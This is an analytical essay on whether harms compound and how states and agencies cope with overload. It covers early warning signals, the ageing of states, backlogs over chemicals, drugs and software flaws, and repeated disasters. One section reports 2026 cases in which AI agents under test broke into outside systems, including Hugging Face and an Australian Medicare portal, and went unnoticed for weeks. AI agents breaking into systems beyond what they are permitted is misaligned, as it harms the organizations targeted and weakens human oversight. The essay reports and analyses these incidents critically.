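Harms can also overlap on the same target, so that the second does less damage than it would alone. Someone who has lost all their savings to one scam has nothing left for the next to take, and a second attack on a hospital's computers does little while they are still switched off. If each new piece of malicious software disables a random fifth of firms, two of them disable 36 per cent, not 40, and ten disable 89 per cent. Each attack then adds less damage than the one before, although having almost every firm offline might cause new problems.

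Some harms partly cancel each other. Measures against COVID-19 nearly stopped influenza in many countries in the winter of 2020–21. A power cut stops online fraud, and two criminal gangs selling rival drugs may take customers from each other. Governments also use the response to one crisis to deal with another. For example, a ministry that has built a system for tracing one poison can use it for the next.

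It is hard to know how often harms compound, because people notice crises that combine and rarely notice harms that cancel. A historian who studied only famous collapses would therefore overestimate how often damage compounds. Overlap in the staff who respond to different hazards is perhaps the most reliable reason to expect some compounding, since it can occur even when the hazards are unrelated.

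### Slow recovery as a warning sign

If a society were losing its ability to recover, people might notice that small setbacks took longer to get over. Some systems recover more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point, which is called critical slowing down. Suppose that erosion gradually raises the threshold in the formula above instead of lowering capacity, which could look normal throughout. People would repair half of any small damage in about 17 months with the threshold at 40, in nearly three years at 70, and in more than eight years at 90.

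Researchers usually look for two signs of this in records of a system over time. The swings become wider because new disturbances add to old ones. Each reading also becomes more like the one before it because the system has had less time to return to normal.

Both traces can be misleading. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), which looked for these traces in students' mathematics practice scores, explains that greater outside disturbance can produce the same changes as lower resilience. This is a serious problem for gray balls because, in the shot noise model, ten times as many incidents make the variance ten times as large, even if the society recovers as quickly as before. The similarity between one reading and the next is a better guide, but it would also rise if the incidents started to come in clusters.

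The signals also don't show which way a system is about to change. About 78 per cent of the students who had early signals went on to a major change in their grades, and the study argues that most apparent false alarms were really such changes. A government could see the same signals before a collapse or a successful reform.

Missed warnings are possible too. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that in a system with many parts, stable behaviour in some directions can hide the signals until the system is very near the tipping point. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that a lack of detectable signals doesn't rule out an approaching transition. In a society, for example, tax revenue might recover promptly from every setback while the courts were close to failing. Recovery from small setbacks also gives no warning of an enormous shock, which could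 push even a healthy society below its threshold.

Early warning signals have a mixed record at best in practice. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a failure to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies, and cites earlier work in which the signals falsely predicted a sudden loss of sea ice. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) adds that in epidemics, doctors can't always tell which disease a patient has. Finance is probably the closest of these fields to the behaviour of states. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) cites Hoarau and co-authors, who found no slowing down before financial meltdowns but thought rising variability could be a sign of risk.

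Lack of time is an even bigger problem. When the recovery rate halves from 0.5 to 0.25 a year, the correlation between one year's capacity and the next rises from 0.61 to 0.78. An estimate from 20 yearly readings is typically wrong by about 0.18, as much as the change itself. Monthly readings would help little, because the record would still contain the same few recoveries. If AI brought a rush of harmful inventions within a decade, statisticians could hardly detect the slower recovery before the decade ended. Recording how long each agency takes to clear its backlog after an incident would be more practical, because it measures recovery directly.

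### Do states wear out?

Historical states offer some evidence that resilience declines with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis, a method for studying the risk of death in people or failure in machines, to hundreds of premodern states. The method estimates how likely a state of a given age was to end soon. If resilience didn't change with age, a 20-year-old state and a 200-year-old one would face the same yearly risk of ending.

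Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of collapse rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. They got similar results from a new database of 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800 and an older one, Seshat, with 291 entries, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

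*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* describes an earlier study by Arbesman of 42 empires, which found that the risk of ending was constant rather than rising. The newer study deserves more weight because it has many more cases, but a rising risk of ending is not the same as a rising risk of collapse. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that worked on the new database, classes endings as collapses, transformations, conquests or changes of dynasty. A new ruling family might take over a country whose farmers and tax offices carried on much as before.

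The dates are also uncertain. Constantinople fell to crusaders in 1204 and to the Turks in 1453, and either could count as the end of the state, so the researchers used a range of estimates. Historians may also have lost track of many states that lasted only a few years. That would be a bigger problem, because it would make young states look safer than they were and explain some of the apparent ageing.

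If the ageing is real, its cause is unknown. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at the expense of the rest. In the computer simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, later states last about 200 years for a different reason. Their populations start large, so they soon have more people seeking elite positions than positions to fill. This does not require outside shocks to accumulate, and rival states annex about 70 per cent of the simulated states first.

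The closest evidence for compounding damage concerns how quickly societies recover from crises. According to Resilience's summary, the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time. Neolithic farmers in Europe also showed signs of slower recovery. These changes took centuries, though, and a few crises known from archaeology can't show whether each one made the next one worse. A drying climate, for instance, could have slowed every recovery even if the earlier crises had no lasting effect.

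### Is there a threshold for modern states?

In an account from the University of Exeter, Scheffer says modern societies can't expect to be immune to the mechanisms that made states rise and fall for millennia. Some past societies survived their crises by reinventing themselves, according to the same account. Modern states differ from ancient ones in ways that could help or hurt, such as insurance, scientific medicine, foreign aid and dependence on electricity.

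*Cliophysics*, a 2010 study of modern African political systems, found that in some countries the risk of a change of system was high at first, then flat, then rose again as the government lost legitimacy and problems accumulated. This only partly agrees with the findings on premodern states, which seemed safest when young. A change of system can also be an improvement, as when a dictatorship becomes a democracy, so it is a poor measure of collapse.

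Models can show how a threshold might work without showing that one exists. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models rival factions that decide whether to accept the government or rebel. In the model, a little discontent is harmless until political inequality has built up, and then it can cause a sudden collapse, often when the rulers look strongest. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test this, so they checked how much the results changed when they altered the assumptions.

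Medicine has come closer to measuring a threshold of this kind. *Dynamical modelling of the frailty index* (2024) uses a count of more than 30 health problems per person and estimates how quickly people acquire new problems and recover from old ones. After about age 75, people tend to acquire problems faster than they recover from them. A similar study of states would need to measure staff, revenue, trust and infrastructure in many countries for decades, and record how each country recovered from setbacks. For AI risks, Kasirzadeh suggests basing thresholds partly on historical precedent and expert judgement.

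None of these studies measures a level of capacity below which a modern state can't recover. Individual cases suggest that any such level is low or depends heavily on outside help. Germany and Japan lost much of their capacity by 1945 and were rich again within a generation, with American aid. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and the country formed a new permanent one only after two decades.

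Erosion can still matter a great deal when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 60. A healthy society that loses 40 units always recovers. After the same loss, the society worn down to 92 has about a 13 per cent chance of falling below the threshold, and the one worn down to 73 has a 45 per cent chance. If there is only a one-in-five chance that a threshold exists, these figures fall to about 3 and 9 per cent.

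## What happened when new hazards outran the agencies that handle them?

Single offices are easier to study than whole states, and several have faced new hazards that arrived faster than their staff could handle. In the queueing model, such an office's backlog grows without limit. Real offices behaved differently in four cases: industrial chemicals, new synthetic drugs, software flaws, and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. We also consider whether the trouble in each case stayed in one office or weakened the state more generally.

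### Industrial chemicals

Chemists know of about 200 million distinct substances and add roughly 10 million a year, according to *Chemistry must respond to the crisis of transgression of planetary boundaries*. Many have only ever existed in amounts of less than a gram. Regulators have to worry about the more than 350,000 that companies have registered for production and use.

Regulators can assess very few of the 350,000 chemicals. A 2016 US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to keep at least 20 chemicals already on the market under evaluation at any time, and gives it up to three and a half years for each. If the agency evaluated only 20 at a time and took the full time allowed, it would finish about six a year. Most of the 350,000 probably don't need a full evaluation, but officials can't tell which ones do without looking at them.

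In 2022 Persson and colleagues took this gap as a sign that humanity had crossed the planetary boundary for "novel entities", meaning synthetic chemicals, plastics and other things new to the planet. Planetary boundaries are estimated limits on nine human pressures on the Earth, such as climate change and fertilizer run-off. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities”*, summarizes their argument as saying that production and releases grow faster than the world's capacity to assess and monitor chemicals. Kunnas objects that Persson and colleagues found a societal boundary, the point at which chemical screening stops keeping pace with new chemicals, but never showed where the planetary boundary lies. Kunnas nevertheless suspects that the world has crossed the planetary boundary too.

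For the question about gray balls, the societal boundary is the more useful one because it marks where the queue of unscreened chemicals starts to grow, but it doesn't measure how much harm those chemicals do. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a later version of the boundary, which set the safe level of novel entities at zero. A limit of zero can't show how severe the risks are or whether they are getting worse, and societies will go on using synthetic substances. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* (2026) reports that Persson and colleagues argued in 2013 that novel entities were probably many distinct threats, so there may not be a single problem to measure.

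The best-known of these threats is PFAS, a family of thousands of chemicals that resist heat, water and grease and have been used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* (2022) argues that nobody could quantify a boundary for all novel entities, partly because of missing data, and proposes one for PFAS alone. It concludes that the world has crossed this boundary, because levels of some PFAS in rain exceed health authorities' guidelines for drinking water in many places. PFAS hardly break down in nature, so their recovery rate is close to zero and even a slow arrival rate adds to the total.

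Regulators began by restricting PFAS one at a time. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, restricted PFOS in 2009, PFOA in 2019 and PFHxS in 2022, along with closely related compounds. PFOA had been on the market for about 70 years when the treaty restricted it, although regulators had understood the danger for only about 20. When the American chemical company DuPont stopped using PFOA, it switched to another PFAS called GenX, which researchers later found in a North Carolina river that supplies drinking water. Restricting chemicals one at a time encourages this kind of substitution, because a manufacturer can usually find a similar molecule faster than a regulator can assess it.

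In 2023 five European countries proposed that the European Union restrict about 10,000 PFAS together, with temporary exemptions for uses that had no good substitute yet. This would stop companies from swapping one PFAS for another, but it replaced many small reviews with one huge one. The consultation drew more than 5,600 comments, and three years later the EU's scientific committees were still working through them, one industry at a time. Manufacturers argue that some PFAS, such as the solid plastics in medical devices, are much less dangerous than the rest. A regulator that restricts the whole group can act faster than one that reviews each chemical separately, but it will ban some by mistake.

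The costs have been large, though courts have made polluters pay for part of the repair. In 2023 the manufacturer 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over PFAS contamination. But there is no sign that polluted water has made governments worse at taxing, policing or running hospitals.

### New psychoactive drugs

International treaties mostly ban drugs by name, so a chemist can often stay outside them by changing a molecule slightly. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) counts the resulting drugs, which it calls new psychoactive substances. Governments had reported over 1,200 by August 2023 (UNODC, *Current NPS Threats*, 2023) and over 1,500 by August 2026 (UNODC, 2026), an increase of roughly 100 a year.

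Even this count arrives late. In October 2025, UNODC (2025) counted 688 such drugs reported in 2024, 101 of them new, and warned that the total might rise. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) raised the figures for that year to 755 and 118. The early-warning system needed more than a year to establish how many new drugs were first reported in 2024.

The number of new drugs appearing each year has fallen at times as well as risen. First reports fell to their lowest in a decade in 2022, then rose again, according to UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025). The European Union's early-warning system recorded about 100 new drugs in each of 2014 and 2015, but roughly half as many a year by the end of the decade.

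A drug reaches the treaty lists only after World Health Organization experts review it and a UN commission votes on it. The commission usually adds a dozen substances or fewer each year, while new drugs appear about ten times as fast. National governments can act sooner, and many drugs disappear without a ban because dealers and users lose interest. A little over half of all the drugs ever reported were still turning up in 2024, so the backlog is much smaller than the running total suggests.

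In April, UNODC (2026) warned that synthetic opioids were spreading into new and often misleading product forms, which makes work harder for health services, forensic laboratories and police. A laboratory that has never seen a drug may fail to identify it, and doctors may then not know what poisoned a patient.

Some governments have responded with generic bans, which cover a whole family of molecules defined by its structure. China banned the fentanyl family of opioids this way in 2019 and a second family, the nitazenes, in July 2025. According to UNODC, laboratories then reported more orphines, a third family of opioids. The most common orphine is cychlorphine, which ten countries have reported. Laboratory studies suggest that it is stronger than fentanyl, and in mice it suppresses breathing at lower doses.

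The switch to cychlorphine followed China's nitazene ban, but the ban may only have sped it up. Cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024, a year before the ban, particularly in North America. Laboratories also find more of a drug once they start looking for it.

In 2016 Britain banned the supply of almost any psychoactive substance, with exceptions such as alcohol and medicines. Shops largely stopped selling the drugs openly. Officially recorded deaths involving new psychoactive substances in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the ban seems to have changed who sold the drugs more than it reduced deaths over time.

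Generic bans probably slow the arrival of new substances that officials have to list, since finding a new chemical family takes a chemist more work than adding an atom to a compound in an old one. They are much less certain to save lives, because the next family may be more dangerous. AI tools that made new families easier to find would reduce the advantage of these bans.

Drugs have done terrible harm without disabling states. From 2021 to 2023, overdoses killed more than 100,000 Americans a year, mostly because of illegally made fentanyl, which is an old drug although the illegal trade in it is new. This toll was heavier than new psychoactive substances have caused anywhere, and it reduced American life expectancy, but tax collection, courts and elections continued. Treatment is the service furthest behind. Only one in 12 people with drug use disorders receives any, according to UNODC,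 but that shortage covers all drugs and began long before the recent wave.

### Software flaws

When someone reports a security flaw in software, it gets an entry in a public list called the CVE list. Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then add details, such as the flaw's severity and the products it affects, and publish the result in the National Vulnerability Database. Companies around the world use these details to decide which flaws to fix first.

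NIST's analysts have been behind since early 2024. Submissions grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). (Published entries rose from about 18,000 to about 48,000, so NIST may have meant that there were 2.6 times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2020.) In 2025 its staff processed nearly 42,000 entries, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up. The rise in submissions was only part of the cause, because a cut in support from other agencies had also slowed the work when the backlog began.

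New vulnerability entries then rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google researchers cited in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The August figure is about three times the 3,500 a month that NIST analysed in 2025. A team that tried to analyse every entry at NIST's 2025 pace would add about 7,000 to its backlog each month.

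It is hard to say how much of this increase comes from AI, because entries carry no standard label for flaws that AI found, and some cloud companies fix such flaws without listing them. Google judges that half of the flaws it attributes to AI let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the others. But it says the difference probably reflects where researchers point their AI tools. Google sells security services and AI, so it has an interest in how serious these flaws look.

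Software flaws are harder to fix than to find. Somebody has to check each report, write a correction and persuade users to install it, and for much free software that person is a volunteer. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program inside billions of devices, decided to stop paying rewards for reported flaws because AI-written reports of imaginary ones were wasting their time. Imaginary flaws have also reached the official CVE list. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 entries from a single source, and that one of the 55 received the highest possible severity score. JFrog sells tools that filter out bad data, so it gains from publicizing such cases, but the finding is specific enough for others to check.

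In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported software flaw. Its staff now give priority to flaws that meet certain criteria, such as use by attackers or presence in critical software, and list the rest without analysis. They also stopped routinely adding their own severity scores where the submitter had already supplied one. NIST moved backlog entries from before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled", which shortened the queue even though those entries had not been analysed. At a conference that month, the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said of rising reports that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

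This may be a reasonable way to ration. Google found that attackers had used only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, an official at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". If analysts could identify the dangerous flaws in advance, they would have a few hundred a year to deal with. NIST says it has always prioritised flaws known to be under attack.

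A list of flaws already under attack can help later targets but not the first victims, and attackers can move quickly. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and the number it rated high-risk rose from 28 to 75. Within four days of the disclosure of a flaw found by an AI research tool, one group of attackers had used it, and five more groups had done so by the seventh day.

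The remedies are mostly still plans. In August NIST asked the public how to modernize the database for AI (Poireault 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to the whole reporting system. CISA is preparing a platform called Gold Eagle that would use AI to sort hundreds of thousands of reports. Only one small office has plainly been overwhelmed so far. But every company that relied on its scores must now do the work it dropped, and many of them have to judge the same flaws separately.

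### Break-ins by AI agents

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into other organizations' computers during testing or training. The known cases are few compared with drugs or software flaws, and they mostly did little harm. It is more worrying that they took so long to come to light.

| Target | When it happened | When the AI company knew | When it told the target |
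|---|---|---|---|
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of them |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI) | Weekend of 11 July | By 21 July | About ten days after the break-in |

Hugging Face's staff detected the break-in themselves and reported it to the police before they knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. They published an account on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI notified Hugging Face ten days after the intrusion. An OpenAI team had already noticed agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June,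 and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites the company's technical report.

Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says staff began searching 141,006 past test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The same two-day search, run in April, would have revealed the earliest break-in months sooner. Delays like this come from a lack of monitoring, which is cheaper to fix than a lack of investigators.

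The Medicare case has the clearest timeline because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the portal and retrieved data that was not public. Nobody noticed for about 54 days. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email and 92 days after it happened. A law requiring immediate notice would have shortened that delay by at most about 29 days, plus some of the last nine if it also specified whom to tell.

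Part of the weakness existed before the AI agents. A 2024 audit had rated Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents "partly effective", according to Information Age. The agency had accepted ten recommendations, according to ANAO, the national audit office.

The break-in seems to have done little damage compared with the work of responding to it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Both had reasons to play down the harm, and the government did not publish the findings of its review. The review involved the prime minister's department, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI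 Medicare Breach* (2026). A parliamentary inquiry also questioned the companies.

The Hugging Face case also involved several outside organizations. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, according to OpenAI (2026), and Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. Anthropic was in talks with METR about its own incidents at the same time. Few organizations can examine what an AI agent did and why, so if several large incidents happened in the same month, some could have to wait for an investigator.

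Governments had almost no rules for these events. Both companies acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they chose whether and when to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules might not have covered the internal model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face breach. In November 2026 Australia accepted 18 recommendations, which include considering mandatory incident reports and a new offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government also promised a regulator and planned to introduce legislation in 2027.

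Some things improved sooner. After another OpenAI agent reached a crime-research database in New South Wales, the company told the state government within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). OpenAI credited new alarms that monitor its agents in real time. This is the company's own account, but cutting the delay from 83 days to two would mean it had learned a great deal in a few months. The laboratories also paused some of their testing and training. No government, including Australia's, lost its ability to work, though a handful of minor break-ins could hardly have tested that.

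### Overload without collapse

The four overloads confirm that hazards can outrun an agency for years, but none brought a government close to collapse. The queueing model's endless backlog appeared only briefly, because officials changed which cases counted. American analysts stopped studying most software flaws, and chemical regulators have never fully assessed most substances.

An overloaded agency can drop cases with little harm when it quickly learns which ones are dangerous. When attackers use a software flaw, analysts can learn of it within days and move it to the front of the queue. PFAS, by contrast, spread through the world's water for decades before regulators understood the danger, and by then nobody could undo the spread. When harms are slow and lasting, the agency may not find out which cases it should have kept.

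Regulating hazards as a group helps when officials can name in advance what makes them dangerous. A law can describe a type of chemical bond or the shape of an opioid molecule. Most software flaws share no such feature, so triage is the only practical choice. AI break-ins may suit group rules unusually well, because they came from a few companies that a regulator could require to monitor all their agents.

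The cases also give some evidence against compounding. NIST's staff worked faster under pressure and processed a record number of entries, though they still had a backlog. All four hazards were putting pressure on rich countries in 2026, but trouble did not visibly spread from one agency to another. The main reason is probably that most of these hazards need different specialists, though software flaws and AI break-ins share many of theirs.

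This is only modestly reassuring about a much faster rise in invention. Monthly software entries roughly doubled in 2026, whereas the scenarios that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse involve a tenfold rise across many fields at once. The evidence also has a survivorship bias, because all the agencies here belong to rich states or international bodies that still had the staff to count their backlogs and publish the results. A government in serious trouble would probably stop counting.

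## Do repeated shocks weaken a society or harden it?

The chemical regulators and software analysts who fell behind could drop cases partly because the rest of the government still worked. Disaster-prone places offer better evidence of what accumulated harm does, because a second emergency often arrives before houses, budgets and rescue crews have recovered from the first. Repeated shocks have weakened some societies, while others have learned from them and suffered less the next time.

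### A second disaster before the first repair

De Ruiter, Couasnon and colleagues (2020), in *Why We Can No Longer Ignore Consecutive Disasters*, define consecutive disasters as two or more that strike the same place before it has recovered from an earlier one. In the summer of 2018, Japan had an earthquake, its deadliest floods since 1983, a heatwave and its strongest typhoon in 25 years. A day and a half after the typhoon, another earthquake cut power to about three million people. Counting only cyclones and earthquakes between 1960 and 2016, de Ruiter and colleagues found that about 800 million people live where at least a fifth of these events came within 30 days of another.

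The clearest measurements of compounding damage come from buildings. A flash flood in Nepal in 2017 did up to 300 per cent more damage to buildings weakened by the 2015 earthquake, according to a study cited in *Exploring recovery complexity in the context of consecutive disasters* (Buijs, Sauer and colleagues, 2026). Losses can also overlap. A flood can't destroy a house that an earthquake has flattened, so an insurer might record the second disaster as mild even though the former residents, now living in tents, are even worse off than before.

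Societies also have limited capacity to respond and repair. Floods in Tasmania in January 2016 used up crews and equipment that the island then needed for wildfires in February. After floods in 2007, Mozambique's government began moving 30,000 families to higher ground. New floods in 2008 displaced another 21,000 families, and the extra cost delayed the project for several years, leaving people exposed to further floods for longer.

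Few researchers have measured how much the overlap between shocks adds to the total damage. Sauer, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the distributional effects of recurrent floods in the Philippines*, simulated how households of different incomes coped with the country's floods between 2000 and 2018. They estimated that incomplete recovery raised the total loss of consumption and well-being by 40 per cent. The estimate depends on how quickly the simulated households rebuild, but an extra 40 per cent is far less than the runaway compounding that Kasirzadeh describes.

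Shocks of different kinds can also overlap. The World Bank's *Disaster's Multiplier Effect* uses satellite images of lights at night to measure economic damage, and reports that floods in Mozambique and Nigeria did markedly more damage where they coincided with armed conflict. Conflict alone would have dimmed some lights, so it is hard to tell whether the two shocks made each other worse or their separate effects just added up. *Applying Computational Engineering Modelling to Analyse the Social Impact of Conflict* (2025) cites a finding that at least five consecutive years of violence raise child mortality four times as much as a conflict of under a year. If that figure covers all the deaths over the whole period, the longer conflicts did less harm per year, since they lasted at least five times as long.

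### Income that doesn't come back

Cyclones give the best evidence of lasting economic damage, because their timing doesn't depend on a country's economy. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, reconstructed every country's exposure to cyclone winds from 1950 to 2008 and compared its later income with its earlier trend. Income fell below the trend and had not recovered 20 years later. By then, a storm worse than nine in ten others had left income per person 7.4 per cent lower, a loss equal to 3.7 years of average growth. The loss built up through slightly slower growth over about 15 years, so hardly anyone would have noticed it.

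These losses are serious mainly when they repeat. If a country suffered such a loss once every 3.7 years and never made it up, its income would stop growing. In slides on this research, Hsiang calls the effect "sandcastle depreciation" because repeated storms act like faster wear on everything a country has built.

In the shot noise model, income lost to a cyclone would have a recovery rate close to zero. This suggests that damage accumulates but not that it compounds, because permanent losses add up. There is also no sign of a recovery threshold. Japan and Taiwan became rich despite frequent typhoons. Hsiang and Jina found some evidence of hardening, since losses were larger in countries with less experience of cyclones.

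*Catastrophic natural disasters and economic growth*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, used a different method, comparative case studies of individual countries, and found that only extremely large disasters reduced output. In the version published in an economics journal in 2013, even this effect came mainly from Iran and Nicaragua, where revolutions followed the disasters. Comparisons of a few dozen countries could easily miss a loss of a third of a percentage point of growth a year, so the results of the two methods may be compatible. If so, moderate shocks do small but lasting damage, and the large losses come when a disaster coincides with political collapse.

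### Crews, budgets and trust

In 2017 hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck American territory within four weeks, and wildfires followed in California. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that at the height of the response, 54 per cent of the staff deployed by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did not hold the agency's qualification for the work they were doing. In 2023 the auditors found FEMA's disaster workforce about 35 per cent short of its target. In November 2024, after hurricanes Helene and Milton, only about 4 per cent of its incident management staff were available for a new disaster.

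An agency in the middle of two large responses should have few staff free, but it is more worrying that the share had risen only to about 12 per cent seven months later, when the next hurricane season opened in June 2025. Disasters don't explain the whole shortage, because cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025 had also shrunk the agency by nearly a tenth. FEMA kept delivering aid throughout, but the audits show that it had very little spare capacity, and the queueing model predicts that delays start to rise steeply under those conditions.

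COVID-19 put a similar strain on almost every government at once. World output recovered within two years, but some other reserves took longer to recover. According to the International Monetary Fund, public debt worldwide rose by about 16 percentage points of GDP in 2020, and governments had reversed only about half of this rise by the end of 2022. In the United States, the number of working registered nurses fell by more than 100,000 in 2021, the largest drop in four decades, but by 2023 it was about 6 per cent higher than before the pandemic.

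Trust has been slower to return. The Pew Research Center found that 87 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020. By late 2023 the share had fallen to 73 per cent, and a year later it was 76 per cent. Measles vaccination among children starting school fell from about 95 per cent before the pandemic to under 93 per cent, and in 2025 the United States recorded more than 2,000 measles cases, the most since the early 1990s. A government that watched only GDP would have thought the damage was repaired in 2021, but its debt and the loss of trust in its health advice left it less able to respond to another pandemic.

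### Populations that recovered better

The best evidence for hardening covers a much longer period. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, studied 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They counted radiocarbon-dated remains, on the assumption that more people leave more of them, and defined a downturn as a period when the count fell significantly below the expected growth path. They then scored each downturn in two ways. If the count starts at $b$, falls to a low of $x$ and ends at $e$, the scores are usually

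$$\text{resistance}=1-\frac{2(b-x)}{b+(b-x)},\qquad \text{recovery}=\frac{2(b-x)}{(b-x)+(b-e)}-1.$$

Resistance equals 1 if a population loses nothing, and recovery equals 1 if it regains everything it lost. A population that fell from 100 to 60 and rose back to 90 would score 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for recovery.

Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered more fully. Of all the factors they tried, frequency had the strongest link to both, accounting for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in recovery. Farming and herding peoples had more downturns than foragers. Riris and colleagues suggest that crises may have pushed people to learn more about their land, strengthen ties with neighbours and pass on useful practices, but they call this speculation.

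Their measure of frequency weakens the result. For each downturn, they divided the number of downturns the region had had so far by the length of the current one. A region's third downturn therefore counts as 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but as 6 per thousand if it lasted 500. The calculation leaves out the time since the previous downturn. Short downturns are probably milder anyway, because the population has less time to shrink, so some of the link between frequency and resistance may be a product of how they calculated frequency.

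The timescale also poorly matches a burst of inventions. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and Riris and colleagues left out any that lasted ten years or less. Ten harmful inventions in one decade would appear in such a record as a single event, if at all. Radiocarbon dates also can't show whether the original population recovered or newcomers replaced it. If newcomers settled an emptied valley, the count of remains would rise again even though the earlier society had disappeared.

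Forests show a similar pattern. *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* found that forests regrew faster where past disturbances had been more frequent. But it contrasts this with studies of rapid, recent damage by humans, in which recovery slows as disturbance increases. Forests can adapt to hurricanes over thousands of years, but damage by bulldozers is too recent for them to have adapted.

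### Crashes, earthquakes and outbreaks

Modern societies also learn from moderate harm, and much faster. Aviation is probably the best example. The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT. Investigators publish the cause of each crash, and regulators can then order a repair on every aircraft of the same type. A crash kills hundreds of people at most, so the industry survives and can apply what investigators learn.

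This system failed when two accidents came too close together. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after faulty software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Boeing was still working on a correction when the same software brought down a second 737 MAX in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft for over a year and a half before the repaired version returned to service.

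Strengthening a society through building codes takes time and money. In February 2010 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake killed about 500 people in Chile. Six weeks earlier a magnitude 7.0 earthquake, which released roughly 500 times less energy, had killed more than 100,000 in Haiti. Chile had tightened its codes after earlier earthquakes and enforced them. Port-au-Prince had not had a major earthquake since 1770, which fits Manheim's point that rare failures teach people little. But experience explains only part of the difference, because Haiti was also far poorer, its earthquake struck close to a crowded capital, and it was still recovering from several cyclones 18 months earlier.

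South Korea learned from a smaller shock. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, killed 38 people there. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval, and in early 2020 it tested people for COVID-19 much sooner than most countries did. The outbreaks were five years apart and the viruses are related, so the government had time to change the law and the change was still useful.

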